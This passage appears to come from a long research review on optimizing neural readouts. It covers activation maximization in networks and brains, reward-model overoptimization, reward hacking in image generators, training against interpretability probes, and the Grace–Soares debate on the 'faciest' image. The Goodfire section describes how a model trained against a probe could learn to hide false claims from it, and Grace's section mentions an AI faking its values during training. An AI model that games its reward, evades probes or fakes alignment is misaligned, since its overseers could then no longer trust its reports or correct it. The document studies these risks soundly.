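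*How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the public recordings, describes the naturalistic set as 640 grey-scale pictures, each showing a computer-rendered object such as a chair or a plane on top of an unrelated photograph. It treats the synthesized images, which were pixel patterns, as off-distribution. So "beyond natural levels" means beyond the responses to a fairly narrow sample of images. But the result shows that a strange image built to excite a network can also excite real neurons, so its strangeness isn't purely a fault of the network.

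In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) compared such images with natural ones. They showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice while recording over 2,000 neurons in V1 with a microscope. Overnight they trained a network to predict the responses, then used gradient ascent to find the image that most excited each of 150 model neurons. Over the following days they showed these images to the same mice.

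In the standard account, V1 neurons respond best to a Gabor, a small patch of stripes that fades out at the edges. The synthesized images instead had sharp corners, checkerboards, speckled textures and curved strokes. In one mouse, the team compared them with the best Gabor for each neuron and with the best of 5,000 new natural images.

| Synthesized image compared with | Neurons that responded more to the synthesized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
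|---|---|---|---|
| Best Gabor | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cut to the same size, place and contrast | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncut | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

Here, checkerboard-like patterns generated with a model excited living neurons better than the textbook stimulus did, although researchers who study artificial networks usually treat such patterns as a by-product of the gradient. The natural patches that most excited a neuron also closely resembled its synthesized image, so these textures are common in small pieces of natural scenes. They look strange partly because people don't usually look at the world at that scale.

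The 150 neurons chosen in each mouse responded reliably, and the models predicted their responses reasonably well. For less predictable neurons, the search might have found images that strongly activated the model but not the neurons themselves.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) describes sets of varied images that keep a V1 neuron highly active. Images changed in random directions produced only about 55% as much response as the varied images, even though they were closer, pixel by pixel, to the neuron's best image. The high responses seem to lie along particular ridges, and a search for the best image finds one point on a ridge.

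### More natural images, and their price

Later work replaced plain gradient ascent with diffusion models, the same kind of prior that Zhou's team used for DINOv3. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) built a more accurate model of neurons in macaque V4 and used it to steer an existing diffusion model without retraining it. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) describes a similar method for the human brain, based on recorded responses to natural images. It produces varied, realistic pictures that match the known specialities of different regions, such as the areas that respond to faces. The paper reports no scans of people viewing these pictures and states that new recordings are needed to check whether they maximize the response. It is therefore unknown how much the realism reduces the response in the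 human brain.

The mouse experiment gives a rough idea of how much activation is lost by keeping images natural, since it compared synthesized images with real photographs. In the table above, the best natural patch did significantly worse than the synthesized image for about a third of the neurons and significantly better for 7%. The model predicted that an average of two in 5,000 natural patches would exceed three quarters of the synthesized image's activation. A diffusion model that can produce such patches should do about as well. So the loss for mouse V1 is modest, and smaller than Fel and colleagues found in FlexiViT. It might be larger for neurons in IT, which respond to more elaborate things.

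### How hard the searches pushed

None of these experiments ran a search comparable to those that fill an image with static. A run of 250 generations with 40 images each shows a neuron at most 10,000 pictures. Nguyen and colleagues' evolution of raw pixels mostly failed on the ImageNet classifier even after 20,000 generations. A monkey's neurons might respond very strongly to some kind of static, but an experiment this short would probably never find it.

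The generator also narrows the search. It has only 4,096 numbers to adjust for an image that contains 196,608, so it can produce almost none of the possible images of static. It can still make pictures that resemble no object, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which used the same kind of generator, notes. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used the same neurons to score searches in two generators, one suited to objects and the other to textures. That kind of comparison can show how much of a picture depends on the generator.

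A search through a model finds only the extremes that the model predicts, so it misses any that the model has not learned. Ponce's images, evolved directly from the neurons' responses, excited the neurons more than images optimized on network models of them, which suggests that the models had missed something. All of these results are best read as lower limits on how strongly a neuron can respond.

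The recordings also don't show what the animal perceived. Ponce's monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a point, so nobody knows whether a monkey saw the tan patch with two dots as a face. Neurons also aren't labeled with concepts. The 2026 study reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning, such as one neuron that responds to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A person uses a great many such neurons to decide whether something is a face, so the images that drive each neuron hardest tell us little about when that decision would be wrong.

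### Changing what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs to change a network's answer, then showed the results to 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. The networks were ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and three trained to resist adversarial changes of different sizes.

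The team limited the length of the change, focusing on lengths up to 30 because random changes of that size don't affect what people see.

Changes designed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, even at a length of 30. With changes of the same length designed on a robust network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original photograph. When these changes targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, with the same limit on the change, had no effect. The effect of the robust network's changes hardly varied for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. People were still less sensitive than another robust network of the same design, needing changes roughly twice as large.

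Human judgement now looks unstable even around ordinary photographs, when a good enough model of human vision chooses small changes to them. This removes part of the support for the hope that human concepts have no bizarre extremes, and that an AI with sufficiently human concepts would therefore be safe to optimize.

The changes are small only compared with the distance between unrelated photographs, which is typically more than four times as long. A length of 30 is about 0.08 per colour value, roughly twelve times the average change that made AlexNet label images as ostriches. At that size, the search can add visible features of a bird to a picture of a dog. A participant who then answers "bird" may be describing the picture correctly, and the experiment had no independent judge of what the altered picture showed. The result is therefore closer to those from robust classifiers, whose scores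 rise when the concept appears, than to those from classifiers that labelled an abstract pattern a starfish.

The images from searches that began with random noise come closer to being fooling images for humans. People chose the intended animal 70% of the time, although the pictures of some animals often weren't convincing. Participants had to pick one of the nine labels and could not answer "none of these", so a vague picture only had to look more like the intended animal than like the other eight, much as a classifier's probabilities only compare the classes it was given.

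The experiment measured how many people picked a label after a glance, rather than searching for the most bird-like picture possible, and rates of 90% or 60% leave little room to rise. Finding an image that people rate as more bird-like than any bird would take graded judgements and a much longer search. A person weighing a plan would also have far more than 800 milliseconds and could ask questions about it.

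## Training a generator against a fixed score

Activation maximization changes an input and keeps all network weights fixed. AI developers more often use a readout as a reward, scoring a model's answers or pictures and adjusting its weights so that later outputs score higher. A search only has to find one extreme input, whereas training changes general habits that affect the model's response to every prompt. An AI built on Byrnes's plan would presumably do some of both, searching for plans that score well and forming habits from them. So it matters whether training against a frozen score also produces a high readout without the concept.

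### A true score that rises and then falls

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, then trains the chatbot to raise the reward model's output. That output is a readout for "an answer people would like". If training pushes it too far, the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising. This is called *overoptimization*.

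Directly measuring how training against a fixed score affects answer quality would require people to judge many answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", score. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the team used 90% of those choices to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

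They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the starting model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The team measured how far each method had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, which Zhou and colleagues also used to keep images close to natural ones. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

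Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $R$ be the gold score relative to the starting model's average. For best-of-n selection, the results followed

$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$,

where $\alpha$ says how much each step gains at first and $\beta$ how quickly the gains wear off. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The gold score rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$, falls back to zero at $d = 10$, and goes negative after that, so the optimized answers are then worse than the ones the model gave before anybody optimized anything. With these invented coefficients, the peak lies a long way out. Reaching $d = 5$ would take the best of about 200 billion answers, while the best of 60,000 reaches $d = 3.2$ and already gets 2.2.

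Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for 60,000 well. In the real experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies were safer to optimize. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which peaks and declines much more slowly as $d$ increases. Reinforcement learning is still no safer, because it moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same gain. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, with reinforcement learning peaking somewhat higher. The team was surprised that a larger chatbot gained less but didn't overoptimize more.

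They attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. They had seen trained models give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

These extremes are much milder than those of an unconstrained image search. Best-of-n selection can only return answers the starting model could already write, so it will practically never produce the textual equivalent of static. The gold score is also a model's output, and it may share blind spots with the proxies trained on it. Gao and colleagues point out that people's judgements can miss what they really want, which the experiment could not capture.

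### What newer measurements add

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimization in these methods too, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

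Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak in the gold score depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. They had 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts, so they could find the $n$ at which the gold score peaked.

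The peak grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxies, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is uncertain which of the two is right. Curves based on $\sqrt M$ and $M$ fitted much worse, explaining 80% and 57%. Growth was still slow when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels.

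Their explanation treats the true rewards of the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ such draws is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. Someone who has $M$ comparisons knows nothing about answers that appear in none of them, so the best possible result is to pick the best answer among those compared. The KL budget $K$, the largest divergence the developer allows, imposes a limit of the same form. Together they give

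$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$,

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. With a smaller budget, the developer misses out on gains that the data would support, and with a larger one the model starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. Collecting more labels does move the safe stopping point outward, but very slowly.

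### Image generators tuned on a score

With image generators, people can see what a score rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tuning the generator Stable Diffusion to raise the score from a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The generator's output changed from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. When it was rewarded instead for pictures that compress into small files, it learned to remove backgrounds and smooth what was left.

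In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) backpropagated the score through the generator to update its weights. This is close to activation maximization, but it optimizes the generator's weights instead of the pixels. It raised the aesthetic score over 200 times faster than reinforcement learning. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator collapsed and repeatedly produced nearly the same high-scoring image.

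Other rewards gave stranger and more informative results:

- The researchers rewarded the score of an object detector for "strawberry" while asking for a bowl of fruit. The bowls filled with more and more strawberries.
- They asked for a mouse, a dog or a bear and rewarded an ImageNet classifier's probability for "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes and acquired cat-like textures.
- With a reward for images that compress badly, the pictures filled with fine texture, and an octopus gained extra arms.

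The strawberry detector is the clearest case in which maximizing a score produced the concept, since the bowls in the images contain strawberries. The cat classifier responded mostly to surface texture, as did the networks behind the images of scattered pepper segments. Both the detector and the classifier scored outputs of the same generator, so the difference seems to come from what each one measures.

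Clark and colleagues report that training a generator against a score raised that score well above what other generators reached. They used the Human Preference Score (HPS), a network trained on people's choices between pictures. The untuned generator averaged 0.270 on HPS, and the best of seven other generators averaged 0.279. After tuning on HPS, the generator averaged 0.354, a gain about nine times the difference between those two averages. Tuning on a rival preference score raised its HPS average only to 0.287. If both scores measure what people like, most of the gain from tuning on HPS was specific to HPS.

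Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a newer generator, Janus-Pro, on three kinds of score. HPS served as a proxy for human preference, the object detector Grounding DINO was used to check that the requested objects were present, and a third network was used to check whether the picture matched the caption. Each score rose when Janus-Pro was trained on it, while unrelated measures stalled or fell. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and training on the detector produced simple scenes with a central object. After about 1,200 steps of HPS training, the measurements began to collapse.

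Every reward also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompt, one with such faults and one without. HPS scored the fault-free image higher in 108 pairs, barely more than half, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 84. The detector gave both images the same score in 143. Because the scores hardly reflected these faults, training did little to discourage them.

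The same study contains evidence that the damage was limited. On a separate benchmark that rates consistency with the prompt, realism and beauty, tuning on HPS raised the generator's realism score from 0.36 to 0.45 and improved the other two measures as well. Adding a fourth score that penalizes visible faults, built from about 200 example images, raised realism to 0.58. Tuning against a flawed score therefore improved the generator in some ways, although it also introduced recurring features that a person would find grotesque.

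*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In semantic collapse, the pictures no longer show recognizable content, and in diversity collapse, they become too alike. *NormGuard* (2026) also lists excessive sharpness, a bias towards certain colours and unnatural lighting. Such faults can disappear as training continues. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), pictures from one common training method improved slowly for about 500 rounds, then developed characteristic faults for almost every prompt. The faults visible in round 830 had gone by round 835.

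None of these generators ended up producing the kind of static that fools a classifier. The starting model is a strong prior, as it was in the 2016 generator study, and training has to find weight changes that raise the score for many prompts at once. Clark and colleagues also changed only a small set of added weights. In semantic collapse, images lose their subject, which suggests that longer or less constrained training weakens these protections, but no study here optimized a generator as hard as researchers routinely optimize pixels.

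### Rewarding a language model through its own features

The scores described so far came from separate networks built to judge outputs. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks (interpretability), instead trained a language model with rewards based on features inside a model. This is the closest existing experiment to maximizing an internal concept through training.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, aimed to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in the open model Gemma 3 12B. Checking claims is expensive because the checker has to search the web, so the team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the verdicts of a checker. The checker was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, which had already checked the claims in Gemma's long answers. One probe finds the claims in an answer, another estimates whether each is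 false, and two more estimate whether an attempted repair has properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim.

Training then ran as follows.

1. Gemma writes a long answer, and the first two probes flag the claims that are probably false.
2. For each flagged claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes the repair.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the repair, and a probe on the copy's activations scores it.
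4. The frozen copy also judges whether the repair is legible and on topic, and the reward is the product of all three scores.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts Gemma's weights, and the cycle repeats for 360 steps.

The trained system, which includes probes that flag claims and a step that picks the best of 32 repairs, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims before any repair, 13 from successful repairs, and 35 from inserting the repairs while Gemma was still writing, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the answer. The original model hallucinated roughly 31% less when given the same flagging and inserted repairs, without any training. Much of the 58% reduction therefore comes from having a good detector rather than from training against it.

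The training did little visible harm. Gemma made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6), and its scores on standard tests stayed close to the original's. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything. The repairs were mediocre. The probes caught 56% of the false claims at test time. Of those, Gemma fixed 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%.

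The main criticism of training against a detector is that it ruins the detector. If a model loses reward whenever a probe detects a false claim in its activations, it can learn to make the same claim with activations that the probe doesn't detect. The model then looks honest, and its developers can no longer use the probe to find out that it isn't. Critics add that the training will change the model in the ways its developers understand least.

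Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that naive versions of the method fail in this way. Its solution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of Gemma. The copy sees only the text that Gemma writes, so Gemma can't improve its score by changing its own activations without changing the text. The essay reports that this arrangement held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model's activations. Prasad and colleagues tested this with the best of 32 repairs and found essentially the same rate of successful repair whether the activations came from the frozen copy or the trained model.

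Using a frozen copy addresses the worry about hidden activations, but Gemma can still raise its reward by writing text that the copy misjudges. This is activation maximization over text, with Gemma as the generator and the legibility and topic scores as the prior. The searches described earlier found prompts that drove features to three times their natural maximum, though most of those prompts stayed on topic. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in their setting learning the intended behaviour was easier for Gemma than fooling the probe, but they acknowledge that more optimization might change this. When they selected repairs by probe score, the share of good repairs kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 256, so selection had not yet reached the kind of peak that Gao and colleagues measured. The same Gemini setup labelled the training data and judged the results, so the grading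 was not independent, though the team audited samples by hand.

Goodfire's essay also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute could supply rewards during training, while slower, more thorough ones inspect the finished model. The essay calls this hypothetical and notes that the tools may share assumptions, in which case a model that evaded detection by one might evade the others too.

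### How the error is distributed

An overoptimized score is a sum $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true level of the concept and $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the expected level of the concept at a high score depends heavily on how often large errors occur.

If $V$ and $X$ are both normal with mean zero, the expected concept level at a readout $u$ is

$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \, \dfrac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$.

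With equal variances, a readout of 6 implies an expected concept level of 3. Half of any increase in the readout reflects the concept, so raising the readout always raises the expected concept level. The invented readout with 10,000 nuisance inputs behaved this way when sampling stayed near natural data.

This changes when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the concept's, the expected concept level among outputs scoring above a threshold approaches its overall average as the threshold rises, so very strong selection does no better than no selection.

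The sum of a concept level and an error can be extreme because both are fairly large or because one is enormous. If both are standard normal variables, a 3 and a 3 are about 8,000 times as likely as a 0 and a 6, because the normal density falls so quickly at extreme values. If the error instead has a density proportional to $1/(1+x^2)^2$, which has the same variance but heavy tails, a concept level of 0 with an error of 6 is nearly seven times as likely as a 3 and a 3.

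| Readout | Expected concept level, normal error | Expected concept level, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The two cases are indistinguishable at a readout of 3. An engineer who checked the detector only on ordinary inputs could easily miss the difference, which would appear only once something optimized the readout.

The concept doesn't fall below its average of zero in either column. Gao and colleagues' gold scores did fall as the proxy score rose, which independent normal error can't produce. Heavy tails could explain a fall towards the average, but a result worse than the starting model requires error that works against the concept, as when excessive length makes an answer less useful or extra texture leaves no room for the pepper. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and true quality are probably not independent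 in practice.

### What a KL penalty prevents

Developers usually restrain reinforcement learning by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, so that the chatbot pays for moving away from its starting point. If $p(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the score and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

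$p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$.

Zhou and colleagues used the same formula to sample images at a chosen activation, except that theirs had the distribution of natural images where this one has the starting model. As with the images, an answer that has zero probability under the starting model stays impossible, but a rare one can become common if its score is high enough.

How much protection this gives depends on the tail of the starting model's score distribution. Suppose the chatbot behaves as before in 99 answers out of 100 and gives an answer with a score of 1,000 in the remaining one. Its average score rises by about 10. If the starting model has a heavy tail, with a probability of about $t^{-3}$ of exceeding a score $t$, the KL divergence is roughly $0.01 \times \log(0.01/10^{-9})$, or 0.16. That is less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If instead one answer in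 100,000 scores a million, the average rises by the same 10 and the divergence drops to 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 10 in both cases.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the score is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while giving nearly all the same answers as before. A small penalty therefore doesn't show that a model is harmless. With a heavy-tailed score, the weights $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ in the formula above add up to infinity, so no best model exists. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, at least in theory.

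Training may never find the bad solutions, because they are only one of many kinds of solution that score well, and real training has to discover rare answers before it can favour them. A score that stops rising at some point removes the problem, because the rarest and most extreme outputs then gain nothing over good ones. This is one argument for giving an AI a bounded readout.

The team also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores were mostly consistent with a normal distribution, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the team also ran a token-swapping search, like those used for language model features, to maximize the score from a reward model called Starling. The best string it found was so improbable that giving it in 1% of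 answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a developer could instead pick the best of roughly 1.7 million ordinary answers.

In this test, activation maximization on a reward model found an input that would be of almost no use to a model trained under a KL penalty. This is somewhat reassuring about current reward models, but the search ran for only 1,000 rounds on strings of 133 tokens, and a stronger search might find a better input. Kwa and colleagues warn that heavy-tailed quantities are common, so a future score that depends on real outcomes might behave differently.

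The penalty has played a modest role in experiments. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but not the gold score, and that its effect was much the same as stopping training early. They caution that this could depend on their settings. For image generators, Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the weight changes after training worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

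### When the scorer changes too

Every scorer in this section stayed frozen while another model, or a selection step, adapted to it, including the proxy reward models, the aesthetic predictor and the copy of Gemma whose activations supplied the rewards. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a newer system that also takes its reward from signals inside a model. It deliberately keeps the network that scores those signals fixed during training and leaves adaptive scorers to future work.

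These results therefore don't cover training that also alters the network computing the readout. In such training, a model could reach a high score by changing what the readout responds to, possibly without changing its outputs. Goodfire's essay gives a reason to expect different behaviour, reporting that when developers try to stop a model learning a concept by removing the matching direction from each update, the model eventually finds another way to represent it. An AI that keeps learning while it pursues a concept would also be changing the network that computes the readout, so overoptimization curves for frozen scorers can't be used to predict how its concept would change.

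## The dispute over the most face-like image

People have argued online for years about what the most cat-like or face-like image would be if a trained network decided what counts as a cat or a face. This thought experiment also combines a frozen scorer with a search for images that score higher.

### A test with cats

The researcher Katja Grace wrote a post asking how complex and fragile human values are. In the comments, one reader contrasted adversarial examples, which come from someone searching for inputs that a machine misjudges, with an AI that optimizes the world for its own imperfect idea of the good. The reader argued that such an AI isn't searching for misjudged inputs, so it might never encounter one, even if many exist.

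The reader proposed finding the image that most strongly triggers a classifier's cat output and checking whether people think it looks like a cat. If it does, the reader reasoned, then by analogy the perfect utopia according to a trained AI would also be pretty good. The reader then quoted the Distill article *Feature Visualization*, which warns that simple optimization produces an image full of noise, and wondered whether that had already answered the question.

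It had, for a plain search on an ordinary classifier. Robust classifiers and better searches can give something recognizable.

Hostile and innocent searches are also less distinct than the comment assumes. Nguyen's team was hoping for recognizable pictures when its search found fooling images. The inputs a search reaches depend on the score, the starting point and the steps, not on the researcher's intentions.

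### Grace's missing nose

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed the gaps she found in the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic. One step of that argument holds that an AI with values slightly different from ours would create a future worth almost nothing. This step draws on a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who imagined an AI that had human values except for boredom and suggested that it might repeat one perfect moment forever.

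Grace replies that this shows only what happens when somebody sets a component of value to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, but networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. She showed eight faces from a face-generating website, without picking the good ones, and noted that the site's faces almost never have anything blatantly wrong with them. She compares a person who leaves out boredom when writing down human values from memory to a child who leaves out the nose when drawing a face from memory. She guesses that writing down values this way was closer to the plan in 2009.

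She also thinks the size of the error matters. The distance $d$ between an AI's values and ours needn't be zero, since people's values also differ from one another, but nobody knows how small it must be. Limited training data keeps $d$ above zero, and more data shrinks it. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and fakes the right values during training, since its real values could be almost anything. As minor further evidence, she says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster.

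A small change to the invented readout from earlier sections gives a miniature case. Keep one concept input with weight 1 and 10,000 nuisance inputs, but cut the nuisance weights from 0.01 to 0.001. On natural data the nuisance now adds only $10{,}000 \times 0.001^2 = 0.01$ to the variance, so the readout and the concept have a correlation of 0.995. Almost any test on ordinary inputs would pass it. If a search may push every input as far as 3, the highest readout is

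$3 + 0.001 \times 10{,}000 \times 3 = 33$,

and 30 of the 33 points, or 91%, come from nuisance. The concept input is still at 3, so this is a disaster only if the nuisance competes with the concept for room. But it does show that a tiny $d$, measured on ordinary inputs, puts no useful limit on the difference at the maximum.

### "The faciest possible thing"

Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's points about values the strongest in her post, asked several people on Twitter what they thought of it. One was Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. He replied with four short objections, the second of which was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". When somebody asked what he meant, he explained that Grace seemed to be saying that AIs can figure out what a face is. He agreed that they can, but said that if you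 ask them for the faciest possible thing, the result isn't much like a human face.

One commenter under Grace's post thought that Soares was confused about how face generators work. The website's pictures come from a GAN, a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture, and the discriminator tries to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs. The commenter thought "the faciest possible thing" naturally meant the picture made from the most probable code. The codes come from a normal distribution, so the most probable code is all zeros, and the commenter posted the picture that one such generator makes from it, a perfectly normal face. The commenter added that Soares presumably meant the image that a discriminator or classifier scores highest, but that nobody uses the model that way.

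That normal face is weak evidence about Soares's claim, which concerns images at the far end of a score, because no readout is high there. The face comes from the centre of the generator's own coordinates, and a code with hundreds of random numbers almost never lands near zero. In this respect it is much like the peak of the distribution that Zhou and colleagues contrasted with its typical samples. It shows that the generator is well behaved in the middle.

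Another commenter defended his reading with an example about essays. Somebody who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one among those people write, which for a language model might be the same word over and over. An AI that tries to make the world as good as possible, by some measure of goodness, is in the same position. He then separated two functions that the face analogy treats as one. The first turns noise into typical faces, and the second scores how good a possible future is. The second is much more difficult because it has to stay accurate when something searches hard for high scores, while the first only has to imitate its examples.

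The fooling images support this distinction, since accurate classifiers gave them near-certain labels. But developers now routinely tune image generators to score higher on networks that predict what people will like, so the claim that nobody makes pictures by raising a classifier's score is no longer true, if it ever was.

Nobody in the thread produced the disputed image. One commenter predicted that the discriminator's highest-scoring face would look at least as strange as older optimized pictures, but acknowledged not having tried it. None of the experiments in the earlier sections maximized a face discriminator either. The closest results may be Fort and Lakshminarayanan's recognizable images of girls and the tan patch with two dots from a face-responsive site in monkey cortex. So Soares's prediction is plausible for an ordinary network and a plain search, but too confident as a general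 rule.

### Classifier guidance

Both sides appealed to a method called classifier guidance. At each of its small steps from noise to image, a diffusion model estimates which change would make the image more natural. To get faces from a model trained on every kind of picture, a programmer adds a second push from a classifier:

$\nabla \log p(x) + w \, \nabla \log c(x)$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the generator, $c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "face", and $w$ is a weight that the programmer chooses. Roughly speaking, the method draws images with a probability proportional to

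$p(x)\,c(x)^w$.

When $w$ is 1, this is the ordinary rule for conditional probability, and it returns natural images of faces in the proportions in which they occur. A larger $w$ favours images to which the classifier gives the highest face probability. Replacing $\log c(x)$ with a raw score $s(x)$ gives the formula that Zhou's team used to sample images at a chosen activation.

Suppose the classifier gives ordinary portraits a face probability of 0.9 and a certain kind of grotesque picture 0.9999, but the generator on its own makes the grotesque pictures a billion times less often than the portraits.

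| Weight $w$ | Which kind the method produces more often |
|---|---|
| 1 | portraits, 900 million times as often |
| 100 | portraits, about 27,000 times as often |
| 197 | about equal |
| 300 | grotesques, about 52,000 times as often |

The classifier scores grotesques only slightly higher than portraits, so the difference shows only at a huge weight. The result would be quite different with a raw score, which has no ceiling. If portraits scored 10 and grotesques 31, a weight of 1 would be enough to favor the grotesques, because $e^{21}$ is more than a billion.

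A commenter who defended Grace took guidance as proof that a system can aim at faces without producing monsters. The commenter argued that a better generator only makes the pictures more realistic, and a better classifier only makes them fit the request more closely. The commenter conceded that turning up $w$ gives bizarre images, but said this amounts to building a good machine and then breaking it on purpose. The commenter also thought that a future AI might plan in this way, with a generator that proposes realistic courses of events and a second network that steers towards the good ones.

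The commenter with the essay example replied that guidance works because the generator constrains the search, which would otherwise return to nightmare images. That is right for most classifiers of the time. But the defender had also claimed that a network trained only to recognize images doesn't hold enough information to generate good ones, and experiments count against that claim and somewhat support Grace. Without a trained generator, Santurkar's team made recognizable pictures from a robust classifier, and Fort and Whitaker made them from ordinary CLIP models.

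### What it costs to stay typical

The critic next objected that guidance achieves realism at the expense of quality. Faces are common in photographs, so staying close to typical pictures sacrifices little when the goal is a face. The critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every image except those with faces would be very hard to guide to a good face. By the same reasoning, a planner tied to typical futures couldn't reach most good futures, because they would look strange to us now.

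Keeping images or prompts natural did cost activation in Fel's and Thompson's searches, though it cost little in mouse visual cortex.

Those are losses in the readout, however, and the critic was talking about quality. In Gao's experiments, the gold score, which measured quality, peaked and then fell as the search moved away from the starting model. Before the peak, staying closer to the starting model did give up quality. Past the peak, it preserved quality, while a freer search could have reached a higher readout with lower quality. The readout alone doesn't show which side of the peak the system is on, or therefore whether a tight limit is reducing quality or protecting it.

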